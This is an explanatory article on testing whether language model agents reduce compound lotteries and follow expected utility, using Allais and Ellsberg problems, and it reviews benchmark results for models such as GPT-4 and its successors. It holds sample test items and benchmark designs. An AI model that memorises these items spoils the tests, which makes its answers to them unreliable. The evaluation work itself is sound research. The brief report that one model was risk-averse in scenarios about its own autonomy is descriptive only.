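# Testing whether language model agents reduce compound lotteries and act with probabilistic sophistication

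## What the tests assume: lotteries, expected utility and subjective probability

Decision theory is the study of choice among options whose outcomes are uncertain. In its standard model, expected utility theory, a chooser assigns a number (a utility) to each possible outcome, weights each number by the probability of that outcome, and picks the option with the largest total. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have used a small set of choice problems to test whether people follow this model. These include the Allais problems, in which the chooser knows every probability, two-stage lotteries, in which the prize of one lottery is a ticket for another, and the Ellsberg urns, in which some of the probabilities are unknown. Researchers now give the same problems to language models (AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt) and to agents built on them.

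Much of this work concerns two properties. A chooser reduces compound lotteries if it values a lottery with several stages the same as the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. A chooser is probabilistically sophisticated if it ranks bets on uncertain events only by the chance they give of each prize, with all of those chances derived from a single set of probabilities for the events. A textbook expected-utility maximiser has both properties, but a chooser can have both without maximising expected utility.

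Expected utility theory also serves as a standard for what an agent ought to prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) reports that the theory has wide support in that role, although few researchers still accept it as a description of what people do. Tests on language models are descriptive, so they can show how a model chooses but not how it should choose.

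### Lotteries, preference and the expected-utility theorem

A lottery is a list of outcomes with nonnegative probabilities that sum to one. If the prizes are $0, $50 and $100, the triple (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) means a 20% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $50 and a 30% chance of $100. The theory starts from one relation between lotteries, "at least as good as". *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses it to define strict preference and indifference in the usual way. A chooser strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q if p is at least as good as q but q is not at least as good as p, and is indifferent between them if each is at least as good as the other.

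A single forced choice between p and q doesn't show whether the chooser strictly prefers one or is indifferent, because an indifferent chooser also has to name one. Testers get around this by offering a lottery against a sure sum and raising the sum step by step until the answer flips. The sum at that point is the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the chooser values exactly as much as the lottery.

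John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their theorem in the 1940s. Its modern form has four axioms, stated below for any lotteries p, q and r.

- Completeness: p is at least as good as q, or q is at least as good as p, or both.
- Transitivity: if p is at least as good as q, and q at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
- Continuity: if the chooser strictly prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture of the two is worse.
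- Independence: if the chooser prefers p to q, then it also prefers p mixed with r to q mixed with r, in the same proportion, whatever r is.

The expected utility of a lottery p, written EU(p), is the sum of p(x)·u(x) over all outcomes x, where the function u assigns a number to each outcome. Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is some u for which p is at least as good as q exactly when EU(p) is at least as large as EU(q). The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, as on a temperature scale.

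The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example of how choices determine utilities. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, then Bangkok has utility 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. Utility in this sense summarises a pattern of choices, and the theorem involves no claim that the chooser feels or computes anything.

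The axioms do not fix the shape of the utility function u, and results are often misread because of this. Suppose a model takes $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The gamble has an expected value of $50, so the model has given up $10 on average. This violates no axiom, because if u rises steeply at first and then flattens, u($40) can be more than halfway from u($0) to u($100). Maximising expected value is the special case of expected utility in which the chooser is risk-neutral. An experiment that only compares a model's choices with expected value therefore measures its attitude to risk.

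The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if "preference" just means what an agent picks, completeness holds automatically wherever the agent has to pick something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, in which case an agent may have no preference between two options. A prompt that demands the answer A or B cannot detect that the preference is missing.

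### Two assumptions inside the independence axiom

Independence is the axiom under most pressure from experiments, and its usual statement hides a step. Take two lotteries over $0, $50 and $100 with the probabilities that Li uses: p = (0.7, 0.3, 0) and q = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). In a first draw the chooser receives p with probability 0.6 and q with probability 0.4. A second draw then plays out whichever lottery came up. Multiplying along each path and adding gives:

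- chance of $0: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5
- chance of $50: 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.3
- chance of $100: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2

The two-stage lottery has the same final probabilities as the one-stage lottery (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). In the von Neumann–Morgenstern framework they are the same lottery, because the definition of a mixture already multiplies the probabilities of the two stages. The framework therefore cannot represent a preference for one draw over two. But a person or a language model reads a description of the lottery and may respond differently when it describes two draws instead of one, so whether they treat the two lotteries alike is an empirical question.

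*Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) treats the two-stage lottery as an object of choice in its own right, so theory can also address whether people reduce it to a single stage. Reduction, previously an implicit step, becomes the reduction of compound lotteries axiom, under which a compound lottery is exactly as good as the single-stage lottery obtained by multiplying out its probabilities. The rest of the independence axiom becomes compound independence, under which replacing one prize of a compound lottery with a preferred one, while leaving every other branch unchanged, makes the whole lottery preferred.

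Compound independence and reduction together imply the usual independence axiom. Suppose a chooser prefers p to q. One compound lottery gives p with probability α and r otherwise, and another gives q with probability α and r otherwise. They differ in only one branch, so by compound independence the chooser prefers the one that contains p. By reduction, each is as good as its one-stage version. The chooser therefore prefers the one-stage mixture of p and r to the one-stage mixture of q and r, as independence requires.

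Segal proved that reduction and compound independence, together with continuity, imply expected utility. He also proved that either assumption alone is compatible with every possible preference relation over one-stage lotteries, so a model that reduces compound lotteries perfectly may still violate expected utility. If a model's one-stage choices violate independence, at least one of the two assumptions has failed, but we can't tell which from those choices alone. Segal interpreted the evidence on people as showing that they often violate reduction and seem to satisfy compound independence.

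A one-stage lottery can be written in two-stage form with all the chance in either the first draw or the second. Segal calls indifference between these two versions time neutrality. Healy notes in *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of experimental economics course slides, that the usual independence axiom, compound independence, and time neutrality together imply reduction. If a model values two-stage lotteries below their one-stage equivalents, a tester should also try a pair that differs only in timing, because a dislike of waiting for the second draw could be mistaken for a failure to multiply probabilities.

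Exact axioms are hard to apply to a chooser whose answers vary from run to run. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) tries to relax them. In its definition, a chooser satisfies reduction up to ε if changing the lottery weights by at most ε repairs every failure. Given the paper's other axioms, the chooser's preferences then have a utility representation close to an expected-utility function. Conversely, a representation within ε of an expected-utility function guarantees reduction up to 4ε. The approximate axiom must restrict preferences more than Segal's version of reduction, which alone puts no limit on one-stage preferences. Still, the result gives a reason to record how far a model departs from reduction, as well as whether it does.

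### From given to subjective probabilities

So far the chooser has known every probability. Economists call this risk, and they call it ambiguity when the chooser has too little information to assign probabilities. Epstein and Zhang (2000), in *Subjective Probabilities on Subjectively Unambiguous Events*, trace the distinction to the economist Frank Knight and use "uncertainty" for both.

The same gamble can be a lottery, a bet on states of the world or a mixture of the two, depending on which probabilities the chooser knows. Healy's example pays $1 on heads, $2 on tails with red and $3 on tails with black. If the chooser knows that all four combinations of coin and colour are equally likely, this is an ordinary lottery that pays $1 with probability 0.5, and $2 and $3 with probability 0.25 each. If the chooser knows no probabilities, it is a bet on states of the world. If the chooser knows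 that the coin is fair but not how likely each colour is, it is a mixture of the kind that Robert Aumann and Frank Anscombe analysed in 1963. In a test on a language model, the wording of the prompt determines which of these the model faces, and a careless phrase such as "a random ball" can turn a bet with unknown probabilities into one with known probabilities.

Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) covers choices where no probabilities are given. Savage described an option as an act, a rule that assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He derived both a utility function u and a probability measure P from postulates about preferences among acts. A chooser who satisfies the postulates ranks acts by the sum, over outcomes x, of P(the act yields x)·u(x). This is subjective expected utility, which uses the same formula as expected utility but with the chooser's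 own probabilities.

A person's subjective probabilities are inferred from their choices between bets. If someone can choose either $100 if horse A wins or $100 if horse B wins, their choice reveals which horse they think is more likely to win. This inference relies on two of Savage's postulates. Weak comparative probability requires that the ranking of two events must not depend on the size of the prize. The sure-thing principle requires that states in which two acts pay the same must not affect how those acts are ranked.

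Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, illustrate the sure-thing principle with a race of three horses. In the first pair of bets, one pays $100 if A wins and the other pays $100 if B wins. In the second pair, one pays $100 if A or C wins and the other pays $100 if B or C wins. The two bets in each pair pay the same if C wins, so someone who prefers A to B in the first pair must prefer "A or C" to "B or C" in the second. They add that the principle is equivalent to the independence axiom when the probabilities are known. It is also the main reason subjective probabilities add up. Savage's other postulates cover ordering, a preference for better prizes on any event that matters, the existence of at least one strict preference, and the existence of arbitrarily small events.

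That last requirement needs infinitely many states. Healy notes that with finitely many states, small changes to u and P can leave every choice unchanged. Answers about a three-colour urn can therefore refute subjective expected utility, but no number of them could establish the theory or determine the chooser's exact beliefs.

Savage's theorem establishes both that the chooser has subjective probabilities and that the chooser uses them to maximise expected utility. In *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability*, Machina and Schmeidler (1992) derived subjective probabilities from preferences without assuming or implying that the chooser maximises expected utility. They named the result probabilistic sophistication. Epstein and Zhang describe it as a two-step evaluation in which the chooser uses a probability measure to turn each act into a lottery, then ranks the lotteries by some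 function V, which need not have the expected-utility form.

The definition places one restriction on V, which is that it must respect first-order stochastic dominance. *Cumulative dominance and probabilistic sophistication* (Sarin and Wakker, 2000) gives a compact version of the definition. A chooser is probabilistically sophisticated if there is a probability measure such that the chooser decides only by the distributions over outcomes that the measure generates, and respects first-order stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if its chance of giving a particular prize or something better is at least as high for every prize, and higher for at least one. For example, a 40% chance of $100 dominates a 30% chance of $100, so the chooser must prefer the 40% chance.

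To do this, Machina and Schmeidler dropped the sure-thing principle and strengthened Savage's postulate about stakes. Savage required the ranking of two events to stay the same for any prizes in bets with two outcomes, and they required it to stay the same whatever the acts yield in all other states as well.

### Where the assumptions come apart

A probabilistically sophisticated chooser can fail the Allais problems. Those problems state every probability, so beliefs play no part, and a chooser can fail them simply because its function V does not have the expected-utility form. Rank-dependent utility, which Healy lists as one of the two most popular alternatives to expected utility, has such a V. It orders the prizes from worst to best and distorts the cumulative probabilities before weighting the prizes, so a step from 99% to 100% can count for more than a step from 50% to 51%. The chooser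 still respects stochastic dominance. In Healy's classification, the Allais pattern violates the sure-thing principle but does not test Machina and Schmeidler's stronger postulate.

Suppose one third of the balls in an urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. In an Ellsberg pattern, a chooser would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If the chooser respects dominance, the first preference implies that red is more probable than black. The second implies that black is more probable than red, since yellow adds the same probability to both sides. No probability measure is therefore consistent with both preferences, whatever the form of V.

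Halevy and Ozdenoren (2022), in *Uncertainty and Compound Lotteries*, note that without the dominance condition, the typical Ellsberg choices do not contradict probabilistic beliefs. A chooser might think black has a probability of 0.4, which leaves "red or yellow" at 0.6, and still make both choices above by preferring a one-third chance of $100 to a 40% chance. That preference would be odd in a person, but it is possible in a language model, at least a weak one that misreads numbers. Asking a few plain dominance questions alongside the urn questions will detect it.

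Healy also shows how to make an Ellsberg test more specific. In the standard design, both pairs of bets pay $100, and the Ellsberg pattern violates both the sure-thing principle and the Machina–Schmeidler postulate behind probabilistic sophistication. If the second pair pays $500 instead, the acts no longer match across the two pairs as the sure-thing principle requires, so the pattern violates only the Machina–Schmeidler postulate.

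Theories of ambiguity aversion drop the assumption that the chooser has a single probability measure. The best known is maxmin expected utility, in which the chooser considers a set of probability measures and judges each option by its lowest expected utility over the set. Healy's example is a bent coin whose chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0, a bet on heads and a bet on tails are each worth 0.4, while a bet on a fair coin is worth 0.5. Under a single probability measure, the values of the two bets on the bent coin would sum to 1, so they could not both be below 0.5.

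Reduction concerns given probabilities and probabilistic sophistication concerns beliefs, but the two are linked if the chooser thinks of the unknown urn as a compound lottery, in which a first draw settles what the urn contains and a second draw takes the ball. Someone who reduces that lottery ends up with one overall probability for each colour and has no reason to avoid the urn. Halevy and Ozdenoren prove that a chooser is probabilistically sophisticated if it satisfies reduction and treats acts like the compound lotteries that its beliefs induce. In Halevy's earlier experiments, people who reduced compound lotteries were neutral to ambiguity. Several groups have replicated this finding, including in a representative sample of the US population, though the association was weaker among French engineers.

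It is unclear whether the link between reducing compound lotteries and probabilistic sophistication should hold for language models. A model can reduce a two-stage lottery by arithmetic when the prompt gives the probabilities, but for an urn of unknown contents it must first supply its own. Passing a reduction test is therefore weak evidence, by itself, about how a model will treat the urn.

People satisfy these theories only approximately. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed 154 subjects who divided money among three assets. One asset paid off with a known probability of one third, and the other two with unknown probabilities. For each theory, they scored how far a subject's budgets would have to shrink to make the choices consistent with it, with 1 for a perfect fit. Only 20 subjects were perfectly consistent with any utility function, and none with probabilistic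 sophistication under equal probabilities. The share with a score above 0.9 was 28.6% for subjective expected utility, 44.8% for probabilistic sophistication and 68.2% for the broadest class, which allows several probability measures at once. When subjects knew all three probabilities, the gap between sophistication and expected utility was modest for most of them. Since every subject failed the exact test of sophistication, the size of a language model's failure is more informative than the fact that it failed.

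### What counts as a choice by a language model

In most tests, a prompt describes two options and asks for a letter, and the letter in the model's answer counts as its choice. To produce the answer, the model scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each step, and a sampling procedure draws one at random. The probabilities depend on a setting called temperature. At temperature T, a token with score z has a probability proportional to exp(z/T). Lowering the temperature concentrates the draws on the top-scoring token, and at temperature zero the procedure always takes that token.

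A tester who repeats the prompt therefore observes a frequency and has to decide what frequency counts as a preference. The usual rule is that the model prefers the option it picks more than half of the time. Setting the temperature to zero gives more consistent answers but loses information, because a model that leans 51 to 49 towards A then always answers A, as does one that leans 99 to 1. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and much of the randomness enters during those steps, so a tester cannot tell from the scores at the final letter how often the model would reach that letter from a fresh start.

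Experimenters often pay a human subject for one of many decisions, drawn at random, which turns the whole experiment into a compound lottery. Healy shows that answering each question truthfully is then in the subject's interest only if compound independence holds. Asking a language model agent each question in a new session removes this problem, because each session starts without memory of earlier ones unless the developer has added a memory store.

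When a model answers the two problems of a pair in separate sessions, no single subject makes both choices. Suppose the model chooses at random, with equal probability, between the two options in each problem. If the tester pairs answers from separate sessions, each of the four possible patterns will appear in about a quarter of the pairs. Two of the four violate independence in an Allais test, or the sure-thing principle in an Ellsberg test, so about half of the pairs will look like violations. Putting both problems in one session restores the single subject, but the model can then see its first answer and adjust the second to match. A result therefore holds for one model version, prompt, temperature and arrangement of sessions, and a usable report states all four.

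The table below sets out what each protocol can refute, on the assumption that the tester has dealt with noise.

| Protocol | What it can refute | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lottery against a sure amount | Risk neutrality | Whether the model maximises expected utility |
| Three options, offered in pairs | Transitivity, and so both expected utility and probabilistic sophistication | Completeness, since every question forces an answer |
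| A lottery against one that dominates it | Stochastic dominance, and so both expected utility and probabilistic sophistication | How the model forms beliefs when the prompt gives no probabilities |
| Allais pairs | Independence, and so expected utility | Whether reduction or compound independence failed; probabilistic sophistication |
| A two-stage lottery against its multiplied-out version | Reduction | Whether one-stage choices fit expected utility |
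| Two compound lotteries that differ in one branch, plus a direct choice between the two differing prizes | Compound independence | Reduction |
| Ellsberg bets with equal prizes in both pairs | The sure-thing principle, and so subjective expected utility; also probabilistic sophistication, if the model respects dominance | Whether the model reduces compound lotteries with given probabilities |
| Ellsberg bets with a larger prize in the second pair | Probabilistic sophistication, and so subjective expected utility, if the model respects dominance | The sure-thing principle taken alone |

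## Testing the independence axiom with Allais problems

In an Allais problem, an agent makes two choices, and the independence axiom requires the same answer to both. Either answer satisfies the axiom if the agent gives it both times, so the tester doesn't need to know the agent's utility function. The economist Maurice Allais published the original problems in 1953 as an objection to expected utility theory. The versions below use the amounts from a 1979 study by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

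### The common-consequence and common-ratio problems

In the common-consequence problem, the chooser picks one of two options:

- A: a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of z and a 1% chance of nothing
- B: a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 66% chance of z

The tester asks the question once with z = $0 and once with z = $2,400. When z is $0, A offers a slightly larger prize and B offers a slightly better chance of winning. When z is $2,400, B pays $2,400 for certain, while A has a 1% chance of paying nothing.

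The zero point of a utility function is arbitrary, so we can set u($0) = 0. Then:

- EU(A) = 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.66·u(z)
- EU(B) = 0.34·u($2,400) + 0.66·u(z)
- EU(A) − EU(B) = 0.33·u($2,500) − 0.34·u($2,400)

The difference does not depend on z, so an expected-utility maximiser chooses A both times if the difference is positive and B both times if it is negative.

In the common-ratio problem, A pays $4,000 with probability 0.8r and B pays $3,000 with probability r. The tester asks once with r = 1, where B is certain, and once with r = 0.25, where A is a 20% chance of $4,000 and B is a 25% chance of $3,000. The difference in expected utility between A and B is r × (0.8·u($4,000) − u($3,000)). Changing r changes the size of this difference but not its sign, so the choice should again stay the same.

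People often switch between A and B when z or r changes. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2024), in *Decision-Making Paradoxes in Humans vs Machines*, give the shares from the 1979 study. In the common-consequence problem, 83% of subjects chose A when z was $0 and 18% when z was $2,400. In the common-ratio problem, 65% chose A when r was 0.25 and 20% when r was 1. Most people chose B when it was certain and A when it was not, a pattern psychologists call the certainty effect. Risk aversion alone does not explain it, because an expected-utility maximiser risk-averse enough to take the sure $3,000 also prefers a 25% chance of $3,000 to a 20% chance of $4,000.

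*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) explicitly links the problem to the independence axiom. A 20% chance of $4,000 is a 25% chance of playing a gamble with an 80% chance of $4,000, and a 25% chance of $3,000 is a 25% chance of getting $3,000 for certain. The options at r = 0.25 are therefore the options at r = 1, each mixed with a 75% chance of nothing, so a preference that switches between the two values of r violates independence. Only a two-stage version of the problem can show whether a switch comes from a failure of reduction or of compound independence.

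The same paper shows that a switch violates independence only if the outcomes are described purely as amounts of money. Someone who turns down a sure $3,000 and then wins nothing may feel worse than someone who wins nothing after choosing between two long shots. If utility depends on what the other option would have paid as well as on what the chooser received, the usual human pattern is consistent with independence. An Allais violation therefore refutes expected utility over amounts of money, but a defender of the theory can still appeal to a richer description of the outcomes. Researchers testing a language model can usefully check whether its written reasoning mentions regret or the forgone prize.

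### What GPT-4 chose

Nobandegani and colleagues gave both problems to GPT-4, in the version that OpenAI labelled gpt-4-0613, with the temperature set to zero. The model chose A in all four questions and so did not violate expected utility. In each case, it wrote out the expected values and picked the larger:

| Question | Expected value of A | Expected value of B | GPT-4's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
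| Common consequence, z = $0 | $825 | $816 | A |
| Common consequence, z = $2,400 | $2,409 | $2,400 | A |
| Common ratio, r = 0.25 | $800 | $750 | A |
| Common ratio, r = 1 | $3,200 | $3,000 | A |

In the two questions where B was certain, GPT-4 wrote that a risk-averse chooser might prefer B, but it still chose A. Its answers varied somewhat between runs even at temperature zero, but it made each of the four choices significantly more often than chance. Nobandegani and colleagues warn that its training data may have included these exact problems. GPT-4 did switch its choices on an Ellsberg urn problem.

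This result covers one model version from 2023, and the earlier GPT-3 behaved differently. According to *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found the certainty effect and other human-like biases in GPT-3, and a later study found weaker biases in GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o.

*Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes a test of the certainty effect that does not test independence. The model first chooses between two risky options, A and B, of which A has the higher expected value. The tester then replaces B with a sure payment equal to B's expected value. A model that switches to the sure payment resembles human choosers, but expected utility theory allows the switch. Suppose u(x) = √x, A is an 80% chance of $100 and B is a 50% chance of $150. A has an expected utility of 8.0 and B of 6.1, so the chooser takes A. A sure $75 has a utility of 8.7,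 so the chooser then prefers it to A. The replacement improves B for anyone who is risk-averse, whereas an Allais problem changes both options in the same way.

### Why an expected-value calculator passes

Option A has the higher expected value in all four of Kahneman and Tversky's questions. A model that multiplies prizes by probabilities and picks the larger total therefore chooses A every time, and its answers match those of a risk-neutral expected-utility maximiser.

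The model does pass the classic Allais questions, but there are two possible explanations. It may have a stable ranking of lotteries that satisfies independence. Or it may have learned to do a particular calculation when a question contains dollar amounts and percentages, and have no consistent way to choose when it cannot do that calculation. The classic questions cannot distinguish between these explanations because the model can do the calculation in all of them.

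The questions can detect a chooser that takes money at face value but treats every chance short of certainty as 10% smaller than it is, which is a simple form of rank-dependent utility. This chooser values an 80% chance of $4,000 at 0.72 × $4,000 = $2,880, so it takes the sure $3,000 instead. At r = 0.25, it values A (a 20% chance of $4,000) at 0.18 × $4,000 = $720 and B (a 25% chance of $3,000) at 0.225 × $3,000 = $675, so it takes A. This pair of choices violates independence in the same way as most people's choices do.

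| Chooser | z = $0 | z = $2,400 | r = 0.25 | r = 1 | Violation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of people, 1979 | A | B | A | B | Yes |
| Expected-value maximiser | A | A | A | A | No |
| Expected-utility maximiser with u(x) = √x | B | B | B | B | No |
| Discounts uncertain chances by 10% | A | B | A | B | Yes |
| Discounts uncertain chances by 5% | A | B | A | A | Yes, in one problem |

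With a 5% discount, the chooser values the 80% gamble at $3,040, still more than $3,000, so it passes the common-ratio problem. It fails the common-consequence problem because the expected values there differ by only $9. A question can reveal a mild preference for certainty only if the options' expected values are close. GPT-4 accepted a 1% risk of winning nothing for an extra $9 on average, which is hard to explain unless it chose by expected value alone.

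### Whether newer models still choose this way

If a model applied the expected-value rule to every decision, the objection would lose its force, because the model would then be a very simple expected-utility maximiser. Evidence from 2026 suggests that many models follow the rule when a question looks like a gamble, but some of them depart from it when the question has more context.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on three pairs of gambles that resemble classic problems without copying them. They compared each model's choices with those of an agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. The correlation was between 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models in the study (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), below 0.5 for conversational models such as GPT-4.1, and 0.14 for 360 human subjects. Comparisons between versions of the same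 open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference between the two kinds of model. Risk aversion alone could produce a low correlation, but the conversational models also changed their answers when Ge and colleagues swapped the order of the options, which no utility function over lotteries can explain.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, November 2026) is a larger study of newer models. It gave nine models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble with a 50% chance of each of two prizes, and varied the sure amount to find the certainty equivalent. When the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent was 9.5 tokens, the same as an expected-value rule produces if the model takes the sure amount when the two options are equal. Most of the models also stayed close to risk-neutral in 13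 realistic scenarios, such as choosing a crop variety or a medical treatment.

Mikaelson and colleagues also compared older and newer models from seven families, using two other language models to classify the written explanations the models gave for their choices. Most of the older models could calculate expected values and usually did so correctly, but they let details of the scenario override the result more often than newer models did. Among choices that agreed with the expected-value rule, the share in which the model ignored the scenario entirely rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that written explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the explanations and the choices changed in the same direction.

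Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. It was strongly risk-averse in six of the 13 scenarios, most of all in those about its own autonomy and influence. In one pension scenario, it noted that the risky fund had the higher expected return but chose the safe one because retirees could not easily absorb a loss. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in a scenario about investing a pension fund.

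The models also became more risk averse as the stakes grew, which is compatible with expected utility. In plain gambles over dollars, Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% of the expected value for certainty when that value was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. The share rose from about 5% to 15% for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two earlier studies add to the doubt about a universal expected-value rule. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, presented decisions to models as worded scenarios and found that prospect theory often predicted their choices. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of human choice, in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains and distort probabilities. How well it predicted the models' choices depended heavily on the scenario.

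*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) mapped the preferences of a small model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, over gambles with three fixed prizes. Each gamble is a point in a triangle, and the point's position gives the chance of each prize. Under expected utility, gambles the chooser values equally lie on parallel straight lines. An Allais problem tests this at two places in the triangle, whereas a map tests it throughout. The model's map did not resemble those predicted by expected utility or prospect theory, but the comparison was qualitative and the model is old.

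Nobody appears to have published results on Allais problems for the frontier models of late 2026. Mikaelson and colleagues' study is the closest substitute, but it used only 50/50 gambles, so it cannot show whether a model gives special weight to certainty or to small probabilities. Its results for dollar gambles also make the outcome of a classic Allais test hard to predict. At r = 1, the sure $3,000 is only 6.25% below the gamble's expected value, so a model that gives up 10% of expected value for certainty might take it. The question at r = 0.25 would then test whether the model is consistently risk-averse or gives special weight to certainty.

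### A battery for all four axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms separately. Each question offered two options and allowed the answers "A", "B" and "Indifferent". The paper scored the axioms as follows.

- Completeness: the model saw each question twice with the options in opposite order. It passed if it chose the same option both times, and failed if it reversed its choice or called the options incomparable.
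- Transitivity: the model compared three options two at a time. It failed if its answers formed a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A.
- Continuity: the model chose between a sure $20 and a gamble that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, with p rising from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. It lost marks if its answers switched more than once.
- Independence: the model chose between two lotteries, and then between the same two lotteries after the tester mixed each with a third. It failed if its preference reversed.

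Tak and colleagues tested small open models, including Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. Across model families and sizes, models scored higher when they wrote out their reasoning before answering. The paper charts this gain but does not give a figure for it in the discussion. Prompting a model to act out an emotion, or changing its internal activations for the same purpose, lowered scores modestly, and stronger interventions lowered them more.

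The published example of an independence question shows how little a high score may mean. It instructs the model to maximise its monetary gain and offers these options:

- A: a 67% chance of $30 and a 33% chance of $10
- B: a 67% chance of $20 and a 33% chance of $10

A dominates B, so any chooser that prefers more money picks A. This includes the chooser that discounts uncertain chances by 10%, even though it violates the independence axiom in both Allais problems. The question therefore tests whether the model can follow an instruction and recognise the larger prize. In a test of independence, neither option should dominate the other, and the prompt should not specify what to maximise.

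The continuity question has a similar limit, because no finite list of probabilities can refute continuity. The gamble improves as p rises, so a chooser that respects dominance will switch to it at most once. A chooser that cares above all about the worst possible prize violates continuity, because it refuses the gamble at every p below 100%. But it takes the gamble at 100%, so its answers also switch once and it gets full marks.

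Failing these questions is more informative than passing them. A model that reverses its choice when the options are swapped, or chooses $20 over $30 when told to maximise money, does not have preferences that a utility function could describe. Tak and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to use models without written reasoning in economic settings. Low scores on such easy questions support this for the models they tested, but high scores are not evidence that the reasoning models satisfy independence.

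In separate questions with no instruction to maximise anything, Qwen3-4B with reasoning enabled switched between the gamble and the sure amount almost exactly where their expected values were equal. Tak and colleagues fitted a curve to how the model treated probabilities, and it was close to a straight line, as expected utility requires. This is better evidence for independence than the battery score, because a strong taste for certainty would have bent the curve. It is also further evidence that the model was calculating expected values. The same model strongly avoided bets with unknown odds.

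Other benchmarks are designed to test competence. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) scored 14 models on multiple-choice questions about economic rationality, each with one correct answer. In one type of question, the model must maximise expected utility. A model can answer all of these correctly and still choose differently when nobody has told it what to maximise.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "independence" to mean the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding a third option to the menu should not change how a chooser ranks the first two. It reports that its models satisfied this axiom least well, while they uniformly respected stochastic dominance. This axiom does not involve mixing lotteries, so the finding does not bear directly on Allais problems.

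### Designing questions with more power

A better test prevents the expected-value rule from deciding the answer, or at least shows when the model uses it. One way is to measure how much the model values certainty instead of asking for a single choice. The tester first offers a sure amount s against an 80% chance of $4,000 and varies s until the model switches. The tester then does the same with t, offering a 25% chance of t against a 20% chance of $4,000. Under expected utility, u(s) and u(t) both equal 0.8·u($4,000) at the switching points, so s must equal t.

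Each chooser in the earlier table now gives a different result. The expected-value maximiser switches at $3,200 both times, and the chooser with u(x) = √x switches at $2,560 both times. The chooser with the 10% discount switches at s = $2,880 and t = $3,200. The chooser with the 5% discount, which passed the common-ratio problem, switches at s = $3,040 and t = $3,200. The gap between s and t measures the size of the violation, and a model that switches at $3,200 both times is probably just calculating expected values. Repeated trials are still necessary because, as *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) shows, random choice can bias the usual common-ratio test against expected utility.

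A tester who needs single choices can set the expected values equal, for instance by offering a sure $3,200 against an 80% chance of $4,000. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), five of nine models took the gamble in at least 94% of trials where it had the higher expected value and in at most 10% where it had the lower. When the values were equal, most of the nine models took the sure option, and their rates of gambling fell to between 11% and 38%. The models may therefore have a preference for certainty that is too weak to show when expected values differ. Favoring the sure option when expected values are equal does not by itself violate independence, so the tester should also try sure amounts slightly above and below $3,200, then do the same at r = 0.25. This would show whether the preference persists when following it slightly lowers the expected value, and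 whether it disappears when neither option is certain.

Using outcomes with no common scale makes it even harder for a model to answer by arithmetic. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) used invented currencies, offering choices such as 10 "Tenits" for sure or an equal chance of 10 Tenits or 10 "Tanas". The prompt gives no exchange rate, so the expected value is undefined, although a model might treat the two currencies as equal and calculate anyway.

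Outcomes with no numbers at all prevent this. If a model ranks the three holidays from the earlier example in the order Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam, the tester can build a common-ratio problem from them:

- Bangkok for certain, or an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam
- a 25% chance of Bangkok and a 75% chance of Amsterdam, or a 20% chance of Cardiff and an 80% chance of Amsterdam

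To satisfy the independence axiom, a model that prefers Bangkok in the first choice must prefer the 25% chance of Bangkok in the second. The model may invent a score for each city and multiply it by its probability. This is maximising expected utility if it invents the same scores every time, but if the scores change between sessions, its choices may conflict, and the written reasoning will show why. The tester should first vary the 80% to find roughly where the model switches, then choose probabilities near that point, because a strong preference for one city would hide a mild violation.

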